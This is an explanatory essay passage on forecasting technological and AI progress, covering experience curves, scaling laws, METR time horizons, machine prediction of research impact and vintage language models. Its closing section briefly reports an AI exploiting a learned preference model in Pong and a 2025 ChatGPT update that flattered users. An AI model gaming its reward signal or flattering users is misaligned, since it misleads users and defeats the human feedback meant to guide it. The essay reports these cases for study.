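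Moore's law and Wright's law can both be true. If cumulative output *x* grows at a constant rate *g*, then *x* is proportional to e^(*gt*) and, under Wright's law, cost is proportional to e^(−*wgt*). This is Moore's law with *μ* = −*wg*.

Béla Nagy and colleagues tested several such formulas in 2013 by making forecasts using only data from earlier dates and comparing them with what happened. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that Moore's and Wright's laws roughly tied for first place. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that Wright's law did only slightly better, and that the two usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether making more of something causes it to get cheaper. This matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise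 a new technology or wait.

### How wrong a trend forecast is likely to be

Farmer and Lafond studied how much error to expect in forecasts based on Moore's law. They forecast the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They made forecasts from every possible past year, using only the previous five annual changes in each technology's cost. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

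They assumed that costs follow a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log *p*(*t*) = log *p*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + shock

In this model, shocks have permanent effects. If a shortage raises the price of solar panels by 20% this year, next year's price starts from that higher level instead of returning to the old trend line.

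The forecaster then makes two kinds of error. Future shocks accumulate, and if their standard deviation is *s*, they contribute a variance of *s*²*t* after *t* years. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from *m* past changes, and gets it slightly wrong. That mistake has a variance of *s*²/*m*, and because it recurs every year, it contributes *s*²*t*²/*m* by year *t*. The total variance is

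*s*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*)

Suppose *s* is 0.15, which is the figure for solar panels, and a forecaster uses ten past changes to look ten years ahead. The variance is 0.0225 × (10 + 10), or 0.45. Its square root is 0.67, and e^0.67 is 1.96, so the typical error is about a factor of two. If the cost has been falling by 10% a year, the central forecast is 37% of today's cost, with roughly a two-in-three chance that the truth lies between 19% and 72%. (The full formula also multiplies the variance by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), because the forecaster has to estimate *s* as well. This raises the factor from 1.96 to 2.14.)

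The average squared error was about twice as large as the simple model predicts. Costs that fell unusually fast in one year tended to do so again the next, so shocks cancelled out less often than the model assumes. Allowing for this raises the factor in the example to about 2.4. On forecasts of more than 11 years, costs also tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted, although few of the technologies had records long enough to test this.

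Farmer and Lafond found that costs that fall faster also fluctuate more. Their fitted line relating the two gives these typical errors for a ten-year forecast from ten past changes, using the simple formula:

| Drift (*μ*) | Typical shock (*s*) | Error in the cost | Equivalent error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0.04 | Factor of 1.2 | About 8 years |
| −0.10 | 0.10 | Factor of 1.5 | About 4 years |
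| −0.50 | 0.40 | Factor of 6 | Under 4 years |

The last column shows how long the trend takes to change the cost by as much as the forecast was off. A forecaster can be wrong about the cost of a fast-moving technology by a factor of six and still predict to within four years when the cost will reach a given level. This may be one reason Albright found that forecasts about computing did so well.

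The price of solar panels fell from $256 a watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013. Farmer and Lafond predicted that it would keep falling by about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Prices have since fallen faster than their central forecast. By contrast, experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades.

These tests favor extrapolation more than they appear to. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that were not clearly improving, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. The errors therefore apply to technologies already known to be getting cheaper. The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use in 1958, on a satellite. A forecaster at that time had no cost record to show that solar cells, rather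 than nuclear power, would become thousands of times cheaper.

### Scaling laws in AI

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss fell as a power of the computation used to train it, much as cost falls with output in Wright's law. The exponent was about 0.05, so ten times as much computation multiplied the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A language model trains by predicting the next word in a text, and its loss is its average logarithmic score on those predictions, where lower is better.

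The scaling law let a company use small models to predict how well a much larger one would do before paying for it. OpenAI accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4, its main model of 2023, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The law did need some correction. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that companies had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

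A model's loss isn't enough to predict what it will be able to do. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to complete a task. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task 11% of the time. With 90% accuracy per step, it succeeds 35% of the time, and with 99% accuracy, it succeeds 90% of the time. An ability can therefore seem to appear suddenly even though the model has improved steadily at each step. To predict when that will happen, a forecaster would need to know which steps the task requires and how accuracy on each one depends on the loss, which is an average over every kind of text.

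Some abilities got worse before they got better. In one test, models had to judge whether someone's bet had been a good decision, regardless of how it turned out. Before GPT-4, larger models did worse than smaller ones, apparently because of something like hindsight bias. Anyone extrapolating that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it got nearly every question right.

Training methods have changed too. Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at problems, whereas the 2020 scaling law covered only text prediction. When the research group Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI, it found one mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Nobody could have predicted this from a curve of training loss, nor can anyone use the loss to predict whether people will want a model for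 programming, tutoring or companionship.

### METR's time horizons

METR's estimates of task length, which the LEAP panel tried to predict, are an attempt to measure what models can do in units that people understand. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, while METR times them.
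2. An AI model attempts the same tasks several times.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success at each task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

A time horizon of two hours means the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The model itself usually takes less time, since models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do.

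In March 2025 METR reported that the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend had continued for the 20 months to November 2026, the horizon would have reached 2^(20/7) hours, or about seven hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) instead reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

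A forecaster who had used only the latest data would have done much better. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the doubling time may already have dropped to four months in 2024. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to 32 hours by November 2026. But in the spring of 2025, forecasters had no obvious reason to trust one year of data over six, and Farmer and Lafond had found that longer records gave better forecasts of costs. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, but still concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

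### What the change of tasks does to the comparison

The one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, so dividing one by the other gives an unreliable measure of growth. The evaluator had little choice but to use new tasks. Even after METR (2026) enlarged the older set to 228 tasks in January, only 31 of them took a person eight hours or more, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The newer set has much longer tasks, but most of the human times are estimates, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

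METR (2026) reports that even with the older tasks, the choice of tasks often made the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If the horizon comparable with the March 2025 figure is 13.5 hours rather than 27, horizons have doubled every 5.3 months since then. If it is 54 hours, they have doubled every 3.5 months. The doubling time would go back to seven months only if the new tasks inflated the horizon almost fourfold compared with the old ones.

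Results from before the latest change make this unlikely. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours on the older kind of task, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The seven-month trend would have given three hours by then, below the bottom of the interval. So progress did speed up, although the difference between, say, 3.6 and 4.5 months deserves little weight.

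The growth rate of AI time horizons is generally better established than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that doubles every horizon leaves the growth rate unchanged, but an error that affects only the later models would change it. This is a risk when the tasks change.

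Researchers also disagree about whether task length is a good measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that task length predicts difficulty for AI well overall, but unevenly between about two and 30 minutes, so doubling the length does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units in the way that the Celsius scale does. If so, progress looks exponential partly because of the scale chosen. A forecaster can still use the trend to predict when a model will manage a 40-hour task, but shouldn't conclude from it that AI is getting smarter at an exponential rate.

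A close fit to past data also doesn't show how long a trend will last. The regression behind the original seven-month figure had an *R*² of 0.98, as *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) mentions while disputing that progress is exponential. But growth that will eventually level off also looks exponential at first. METR rejects such a curve because it sees no sign of a slowdown yet, and points out that small differences in the early data would imply very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to predict a particular ceiling, but there could still be one.

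### A forecast and its revision

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, used the trend to forecast the time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run rate implied a little under 20 hours. Because progress might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this forecast was much too low, and her new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

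The 27 hours reported in November are much closer to her first forecast than to her second. This suggests that one surprising measurement, with a confidence interval more than 60 hours wide, was a poor reason to abandon a trend fitted to many models. It doesn't prove that the revision was a mistake, because the newer tasks may be harder than the ones she had in mind and the year was not over.

Cotra also doubts that time horizons will mean much for very long tasks. An hour of debugging is hard to split among several people, but a team can usually divide a year-long software project into pieces that take a few weeks each. If models could reliably do 80-hour tasks, groups of them might manage projects of almost any length, in which case the time horizon that forecasters extrapolate would no longer limit what models could do.

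### From a measured trend to its effects

If the trend continues from 27 hours, the horizon has to double 6.2 times to reach 2,000 hours, a working year. This would take until about autumn 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling, or mid-2030 at seven. If 27 hours is double the true figure, the faster forecast slips by only 3.6 months. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) calculates similar dates, but warns that they don't predict when customers will stop buying software and have AI write it instead.

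One reason is that METR's tasks come with clearer instructions than most jobs, and a computer can usually check the results. Models do worse on tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from her organisation, Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

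The commentator Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about AI's work inside the companies. Faisal reports that Naam put the time horizon at an 80% success rate at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. The exact ratios are doubtful, because he estimated the higher figures from other benchmarks and employees may save their most awkward problems for AI. But a gap of even roughly this size would matter more to an employer than the difference between the two doubling times.

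Extrapolation also can't begin until there is something to measure. METR's chart, published in 2025, starts with models from 2019. Szilard had no data on nuclear chain reactions to extrapolate from in 1934, and Hardy had none on public-key encryption in 1940. For a new research result, a forecaster has to use the rate of progress of some older technology, and choosing which one is a matter of judgement.

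In his 1965 article, Moore predicted that cheap chips would lead to home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment. These were excellent forecasts, but he made them by thinking about what people might want, and someone else could have drawn the same curve and predicted only better radar. He did not discuss how communication between people would change once they all carried portable equipment.

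## Machine predictions of which research will matter

A new research result has no trend to extrapolate, but people can look up what came of millions of older papers, including those that led nowhere. Researchers have used these records to train programs to tell useful papers from the rest. Others have asked language models to predict what scientists will achieve next. A few have trained models only on old books and newspapers, to find out how much of the later twentieth century someone reading them at the time could have predicted.

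### Turning a paper into a score

The first step is to describe each paper with numbers that a program can use. Researchers can do this by counting words or, more recently, by running the title and abstract through a language model that produces a list of several hundred numbers. Papers on similar subjects get similar lists. Researchers can add other features, such as how many citations a paper receives in its first two years and what kinds of papers cite it. The program then goes through thousands of old papers, each labelled a success or a failure, finds combinations of features that are more common among the successes, and uses them to score new papers.

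Researchers usually count a paper as a success if a patent, a clinical trial or a medical guideline cites it, because the outcome a model is trained to predict has to be something a computer can look up.

A fair test uses papers the model was not trained on, preferably from later years. Masclans, Hasan and Cohen (2024), in *Measuring the Commercial Potential of Science*, trained a separate model for each year from 2000 to 2020. The model for 2020 learned from articles published between 2006 and 2015 and from patent records up to 2019, then scored articles published in 2020. A model trained on a random sample from all years might have gained hindsight by learning what later happened to a discovery's follow-up papers. Some hindsight was still possible because all the models used the same language model to process abstracts, and its training text included articles published after the earlier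 models' dates.

### How well the programs do

In *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019) tried to predict whether a clinical trial or guideline would ever cite a biomedical paper. Their program used 22 features, of which one was the paper's citations per year, six described its subject (such as whether it dealt with humans, animals or molecules), and 15 summarised the subjects of the papers that cited it. With only two years of data after publication, the program was right 84% of the time.

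This is less impressive than it sounds. Only 18% of the research articles published in 1995 had received a clinical citation 20 years later, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 82% of the time. The F1 score, which was 0.56, is more informative. It combines precision, the share of flagged papers that turn out to be hits, with recall, the share of hits that the program flags:

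F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 19% of the tested papers were hits, an accuracy of 84% and an F1 of 0.56 imply that the program flagged about 174 of every 1,000 papers. Of those, 102 were hits, and the program missed another 88 hits. A program that always answers "no" finds no hits and has an F1 of 0.

Hutchins and colleagues also compared the program with 985 expert ratings. Given the same information, the program was right 81% of the time and the experts 69%. But the experts had answered a different question, about whether the results could substantially improve human health, so they may have recognised progress that does not show up in citations.

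Most of the program's success came from the citing papers. Given only the paper's own subject, it had an F1 of 0.36, compared with 0.68 given all the citations to date. The program therefore mostly detects that medical researchers have already taken an interest. This is useful to a funder choosing what to support next, but it is easier than foreseeing a use when the result first appears.

Programs that use only the text can score a paper on the day it comes out. Masclans and colleagues built models that use an article's abstract to predict whether a patent will cite it and the patent's owner will later pay to renew the patent, a sign that the owner still expects to profit. The models' average AUC was 0.82, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. In a test on 5.2 million later articles from American universities, renewed patents cited 15.6% of the articles in the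 top quarter of scores and 0.7% of those in the bottom quarter. To check that the models were not just responding to commercial language, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite 50,000 abstracts to sound more commercial, and found no significant change in the results.

*Translation Readiness Index* (McCarthy, Amarasiri and Gong, 2026) defines success more narrowly, as a paper that describes the same invention as a patent, typically by the same people. The index distinguished 9,431 such papers from 11,179 others, matched where possible by journal, year and subject, with an AUC of 0.774. Words such as "novel", "prototype" and "device" were more common in the papers paired with patents, and "investigated", "revealed" and "mortality" in the others. But people who patent an invention usually have a use in mind, so the index may partly be identifying papers whose authors had already foreseen a use.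 McCarthy and colleagues also tested the index on a random split of the papers instead of on later years, and they warn that it does not predict whether anyone will commercialise a paper.

*Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research* (Nelson, Gray and colleagues, 2022) reports the highest scores. Its program was trained on medical papers published up to 2013 and tested on papers from the next four years. It reached an AUC of 0.92 for predicting which papers would be cited in guidelines or policy documents. Some of its features were citation counts collected in 2019, years after the test papers were published. But in a separate test on papers from all years, a version that used only titles and abstracts still reached 0.89, compared with 0.77 for a program that used only citations per year.

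Part of this success probably comes from recognizing a paper's subject, since guidelines cite some branches of medicine much more than others. *What predicts citation counts and translational impact in headache research?* reports an AUC of only 0.71 for the same kind of prediction within a single specialty, although its model was trained on just 8,600 papers.

### The base-rate problem

An AUC does not depend on how common important papers are, so it can look excellent even when nearly all the papers a program flags are unimportant. Suppose that 1% of papers matter, and that a program is right 80% of the time both for papers that matter and for papers that don't. Out of 10,000 papers, 100 matter, and the program flags 80 of them. It also flags 20% of the other 9,900, or 1,980 papers, so it flags about 25 papers that don't matter for each one that does.

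| Share of papers that matter | Hits flagged per 10,000 papers | Duds flagged | Duds per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 1,800 | About 2 |
| 1% | 80 | 1,980 | About 25 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,998 | About 250 |

The bottom row is plausible. Nelson and colleagues started with 17.1 million medical papers that had at least one citation, and found that only 16,752, about 0.1%, were cited in guidelines or policy documents. They then discarded most of the other papers so that the program trained on roughly equal numbers of papers with and without such a citation.

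Such a test can still be useful. In the middle row, reading only the flagged papers, about a fifth of the total, would turn up 80% of the hits. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A test for dangerous research might be a sensible way to decide which papers an expert should review, but a terrible way to decide which papers to suppress. To get down to one false alarm per hit in the middle row while still catching 80% of the hits, the test would have to correctly classify 99.2% of the papers that do not matter.

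### Late bloomers and the meaning of a citation

Some papers attract little attention for decades and then become important. People who study citations call them "sleeping beauties". In 1958, for example, the chemists William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a quicker and safer way to make graphite oxide. The paper was fairly obscure until after 2004, when physicists in Manchester reported isolating graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Graphite oxide turned out to be a convenient starting material for making graphene-like sheets in bulk, and the paper has since been cited thousands of times.

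A program that relies on early citations will usually miss a sleeping beauty. One that uses only the abstract may be trained on misleading labels. In the training data for the 2020 model, an article from 2006 counts as a failure if no renewed patent had cited it by 2019. Any sleeping beauties among those articles therefore train the model to predict failure for similar papers. Masclans and colleagues accept this limitation and say they are measuring fairly immediate commercial use. Among the papers that renewed patents eventually cited, the first such citation came after 3.5 years on average.

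Waiting 50 years to label the papers would fix the labels, but the program would then be trained on 50-year-old science. Even correct labels might not help much. Graphite oxide became important because of a discovery that other people made 46 years later, and no program could have predicted this from the 1958 abstract.

A patent citation also doesn't show that research affected society. Companies take out some patents to block competitors or gain bargaining power, and Masclans and colleagues quote an estimate that 60% of patented inventions in the United States end up in a new product or process. They argue that even a defensive patent shows that a company thinks an invention is worth money. This is a good reason to use their measure for what companies believe, but not for what an invention will do to society. Clinical citations have a similar weakness, since many trials fail. In the study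 by Hutchins and colleagues, high-scoring papers were only slightly more likely than low-scoring ones to be behind trials that reported positive results or moved to the next phase.

Counting direct citations undervalues foundational research the most, because such research is usually two to four citations away from a patent. Hutchins and colleagues found that clinical articles had cited the work behind every Nobel Prize in medicine from 1995 to 2018 except the 2017 prize, for discovering how the body keeps daily time. The four key papers behind that prize had appeared in 1984. So the measure eventually picks up most famous discoveries, at least in medicine. But a score doesn't show how the research will be used, or whether that use will do good or harm.

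### Language models as forecasters

Language models can answer more specific questions about what scientists will achieve, how and when, but their training text often includes the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a fairly small model could tell which of two rival ideas reinterpreted the evidence, such as Einstein's relativity or Hendrik Lorentz's ether. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names and 48% of the time when the names were disguised, compared with 50% for guessing. It always got the relativity case right, even with disguised names, because the algebra revealed which theory it was.

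Hindsight is as hard to remove from models as it is from people. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to act as if its training had ended earlier does not reliably stop it from using what it learned from later text. Asking only about events after its actual knowledge cutoff is safer.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, did this with a test called CUSP. They collected 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, mostly from *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and lists of popular AI papers. From these they made three kinds of question with definite answers: whether a given advance would happen by a certain date, which of four approaches would achieve it, and in which month it would appear. They put the questions to six models. These are the results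 for advances after each model's cutoff:

| Model | Training text ends | Right approach (guessing: 25%) | Whether it would happen (guessing: 50%) | Average date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 79% | 49% | 10 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 70% | 53% | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 59% | 48% | 16 months late |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 53% | 52% | 36 months late |
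| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 47% | 53% | 26 months late |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 43% | 45% | 5 months late |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognising how an advance might come about but poor at forecasting whether and when it will. The first claim seems right, though choosing from four approaches is much easier than thinking of one. When the models had to propose their own approach, even GPT-5.4 averaged only 5 out of 10.

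GPT-5.4 also scored only 50% on advances from before its cutoff, which weakens the evidence on whether models can predict that an advance will happen. If a model fails a test even when its training text could have included the answers, the test can't show that it lacks foresight. The questions may depend too much on small details. One asked whether a new type of drug would strengthen the pain relief that mice get from morphine and fentanyl without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 wrongly said no, then wrongly said yes to an altered version in which the drug would not strengthen the pain relief.

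Selection on success again partly explains why the predicted dates were too late. Every date question was about something that had happened by March 2026, but the models had no information indicating this. A forecaster who thought an advance equally likely in 2025, 2027 or 2029 might sensibly answer 2027, and would look two years too pessimistic if it came in 2025. Llama 3.3 probably had the smallest error because it tended to predict early dates, rather than because its scientific knowledge was best.

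A few questions were about events that had not yet happened, which avoids the problem. In one, the models had to predict when the best score on a test of operating a computer would rise from 79.6%, the record in April 2026, to 83%. The score reached 83% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. Like the human forecasters who underestimated AI, the models expected slower progress than occurred, though this is only one question.

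Given the same background material on 100 advances in AI, people were right about whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. But the people answered after many of the events had occurred, and although Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised, some hindsight may have remained. GPT-4o also has the oldest training text of the six models, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

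Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the score for choosing the right approach rose from 53% to 79%, while the score for predicting whether an advance would happen did not rise. GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may well be better at choosing the right approach. It is harder to guess how well they would predict whether an advance will happen until somebody writes better questions.

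Special training may also improve predictions. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on pairs of research ideas beat much larger models at predicting which of two ideas would score higher on a benchmark. This is a modest kind of foresight, since somebody has already thought of both ideas and chosen the benchmark.

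When models write their own forecasts, vagueness is again a problem. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models a field's literature up to a certain date and asked for up to five ideas that researchers would pursue. Another model then compared these ideas with later papers. Models from the Qwen2.5 family scored higher than GPT-4.1, but they also made broader forecasts, and Li and colleagues could not tell how much of the advantage came from this breadth.

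### Models trained on old text

The advances in CUSP are too recent for anyone to know their wider effects. To study longer lags, researchers have built "vintage" models, trained only on text from before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931.

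Levine and colleagues first used the model talkie to measure the surprise of later history. A text's surprise is its logarithmic score under the model, which is higher for less probable text. They scored almost 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and divided each score by the description's length. Average surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

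This is what we would expect if the distant future is harder to foresee, but the measure also depends on the words used to describe events. Neil Armstrong was less than five months old at the end of 1930, so even a model that predicted the 1969 Moon landing with certainty would assign his name a low probability. Asking talkie for the probability of a Moon landing by 1970 would be more informative.

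Some later knowledge also leaked into talkie, including details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version could list laws that President Franklin Roosevelt signed in the 1930s. Such leaks can happen when a library records the wrong date for a document, or when an old book has a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues also used recent Claude models to help turn talkie into a chatbot, and they acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour.

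In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) asked several vintage models, including their own TypewriterLM, about 1,744 historical events to check for leaks of information from after each model's cutoff. On the more lenient of two scoring rules, the chatbot version of talkie showed knowledge of 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, and TypewriterLM showed knowledge of up to 0.6%. They traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running publications that the library had filed under the year each series began.

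These rates are low partly because the models do poorly on history in general. On the stricter rule, which also required the right year, talkie scored only 34.5% on events before its cutoff, and GPT-1900, trained on text from before 1900, scored 5.6%. A model that retains so little of its training text could have been trained on text about later events and not retained that either. Larger models should retain more about the past, but also more of any leaked text.

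Anyone who wants a model of the past currently has to choose between one with broad historical knowledge and one that wasn't trained on later events. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models represent earlier periods. On questions of historical knowledge, the modern model Kimi K3 scored 94% and talkie's chatbot version scored 23%, but Kimi K3's training text also covers what happened after those periods.

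### Running the past again

A researcher could ask a vintage model whose training text ends in 1938 how likely an atomic bomb is, with and without Hahn's fission results in the prompt. Repeating this a thousand times would measure how much the results change the answer. Each run starts from the same model, so the information given in one run would not affect the next. Historians can't run this test on the Szilard of 1938 and have to rely on what he happened to write down.

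The same model could also score every physics paper published that year, a comparison that human records rarely allow. If fission stood out, we would know that its importance was visible in the published record. But if 50 forgotten papers scored just as high, picking out fission must have taken luck or other information.

Researchers could also compare models with different training-data cutoffs to find out when an outcome became foreseeable. Economic historians have built one such family, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Other teams have trained models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, mainly to test financial forecasts without hindsight.

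A good forecast from a model with no access to later information would show that the evidence was available in print, though not that anyone at the time would have put it together. A bad forecast would show much less, because the model might be too weak to use the evidence, or the evidence might not have been in print, as with Szilard's secret patent.

Levine and colleagues propose the harder test of whether a vintage model can come up with later inventions by itself. Their examples are Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on the process behind photocopiers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested the most ambitious version, in which a model trained on text up to 1911 would have to discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*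 (2026), a project called Machina Mirabilis has attempted something like this.

Even if a model's training data contains no later knowledge, the person running the test can introduce hindsight. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* describes a version of the test that would give the model observations from before relativity and some requirements that any theory has to meet. Whoever chooses these knows which ones Einstein needed. A fairer test would supply all the puzzles physicists were discussing in 1911, most of which had nothing to do with gravity.

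Today's vintage models are probably too weak for such tests. Levine and colleagues showed talkie, a model trained on text from before digital computers existed, some example Python programs and asked it to write new ones. It succeeded only with very simple programs. In its most interesting success, it took a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

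## What was expected of foundational AI papers when they appeared

Until vintage models improve, the best way to learn what people expected of a paper is to read it alongside what others wrote at the time. Six well-known AI results make a reasonable test: backpropagation (1986), AlexNet (2012), generative adversarial networks (2014), the transformer (2017), learning from human preferences (2017) and GPT-2 (2019).

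This list leaves out promising work that led to little. For example, Geoffrey Hinton's group presented capsule networks, a new design for recognising images, at the same 2017 conference where the transformer appeared. The press covered them enthusiastically, but few people use them today.

### What the researchers said their work was for

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture, into an output by passing it through layers of simple units. The connections between units have adjustable strengths, called weights. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, so that a program can correct them all slightly. Versions of the method existed in the 1970s, but David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous with *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (1986). They demonstrated it on toy problems, such as learning who was related to whom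 in two invented families. They were partly interested in psychology, and at the end of the paper they acknowledged that the brain probably does not learn this way and suggested looking for a method it might use.

In 1988 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who had written an influential critique of earlier neural networks, doubted that the success of backpropagation on small problems would carry over to large ones. By the mid-1990s banks were using networks trained with backpropagation to read cheques, but the method, popularised in 1986, took 26 years to become dominant in AI.

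In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network, later called AlexNet, on 1.2 million labelled photographs. In that year's ImageNet contest, the correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The three researchers expected the results to improve just with faster chips and more data, and hoped to move on to video. They were right about both. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) put the best image recognition programs at 98% accuracy, compared with 95% for people. Google bought the researchers' company within months and was using the technology to search people's photos by mid-2013. The 2012 paper did not discuss surveillance, but by 2023 people were using visual recognition to identify and persecute minorities, according to *Protecting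 Society from AI Misuse* (2023).

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) aimed to generate pictures rather than label them as AlexNet did. The researchers trained two networks against each other, one to produce pictures and the other to tell them from real ones, and compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. They did not claim that their pictures were better than those from other methods. They suggested five extensions, all technical, and named no application. Two years later the AI researcher Yann LeCun called adversarial training the most interesting idea in machine learning in ten years, but he was praising the idea, not predicting its uses.

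Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). Earlier translation programs processed a sentence one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the previous one. A transformer compares every word with every other word at once, which lets many chips share the work. The researchers tested it on translation and on working out the grammatical structure of sentences, and planned to extend it to images, audio and video. They did not mention conversation, programming or any effect on society.

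Vaswani and colleagues trained their best model for "Attention Is All You Need" in three and a half days on eight chips, which would have cost about $1,000 at $1.50 an hour per chip. They noticed that bigger models did better, but did not suggest how much bigger companies would make them. The NIPS conference accepted the paper for a poster session. About five and a half years after the paper appeared, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is built on the architecture it introduced, the transformer. Training GPT-4 probably took about a million times as much computation as training the paper's best model.

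ChatGPT also depended on a paper that had nothing to do with text. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach programs tasks that people can recognise but not easily define. Their method has three parts:

1. A program controls a simulated robot or plays an Atari game, and a person watches two clips of a second or two and picks the better one.
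2. A second network learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. If one clip scores 2 points more than another, the predicted chance that the person prefers it is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%.
3. The program practises getting high scores from this network, so it needs human judgement on less than 1% of what it does.

Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 human comparisons of its behavior, collected in under an hour. They worried that powerful AI might pursue the wrong goals, and hoped their method would eventually help it serve "complex human values". *Wired* covered the work under a headline about "two giants of AI", OpenAI and DeepMind, teaming up to head off "the robot apocalypse". Companies now use later versions of the method to make chatbots helpful and polite, which is the kind of use the researchers wanted, but it has also made chatbots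 much easier to sell.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) described an early version of a later problem. When the researchers collected all the human comparisons at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. It had exploited a weakness in the network trained to predict human preferences. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. The flattery arose partly because the company had given too much weight to users' ratings of answers. A reader in 2017 could have foreseen that programs would exploit mistakes in human feedback, but would have had to guess that flattery would be one of the results.

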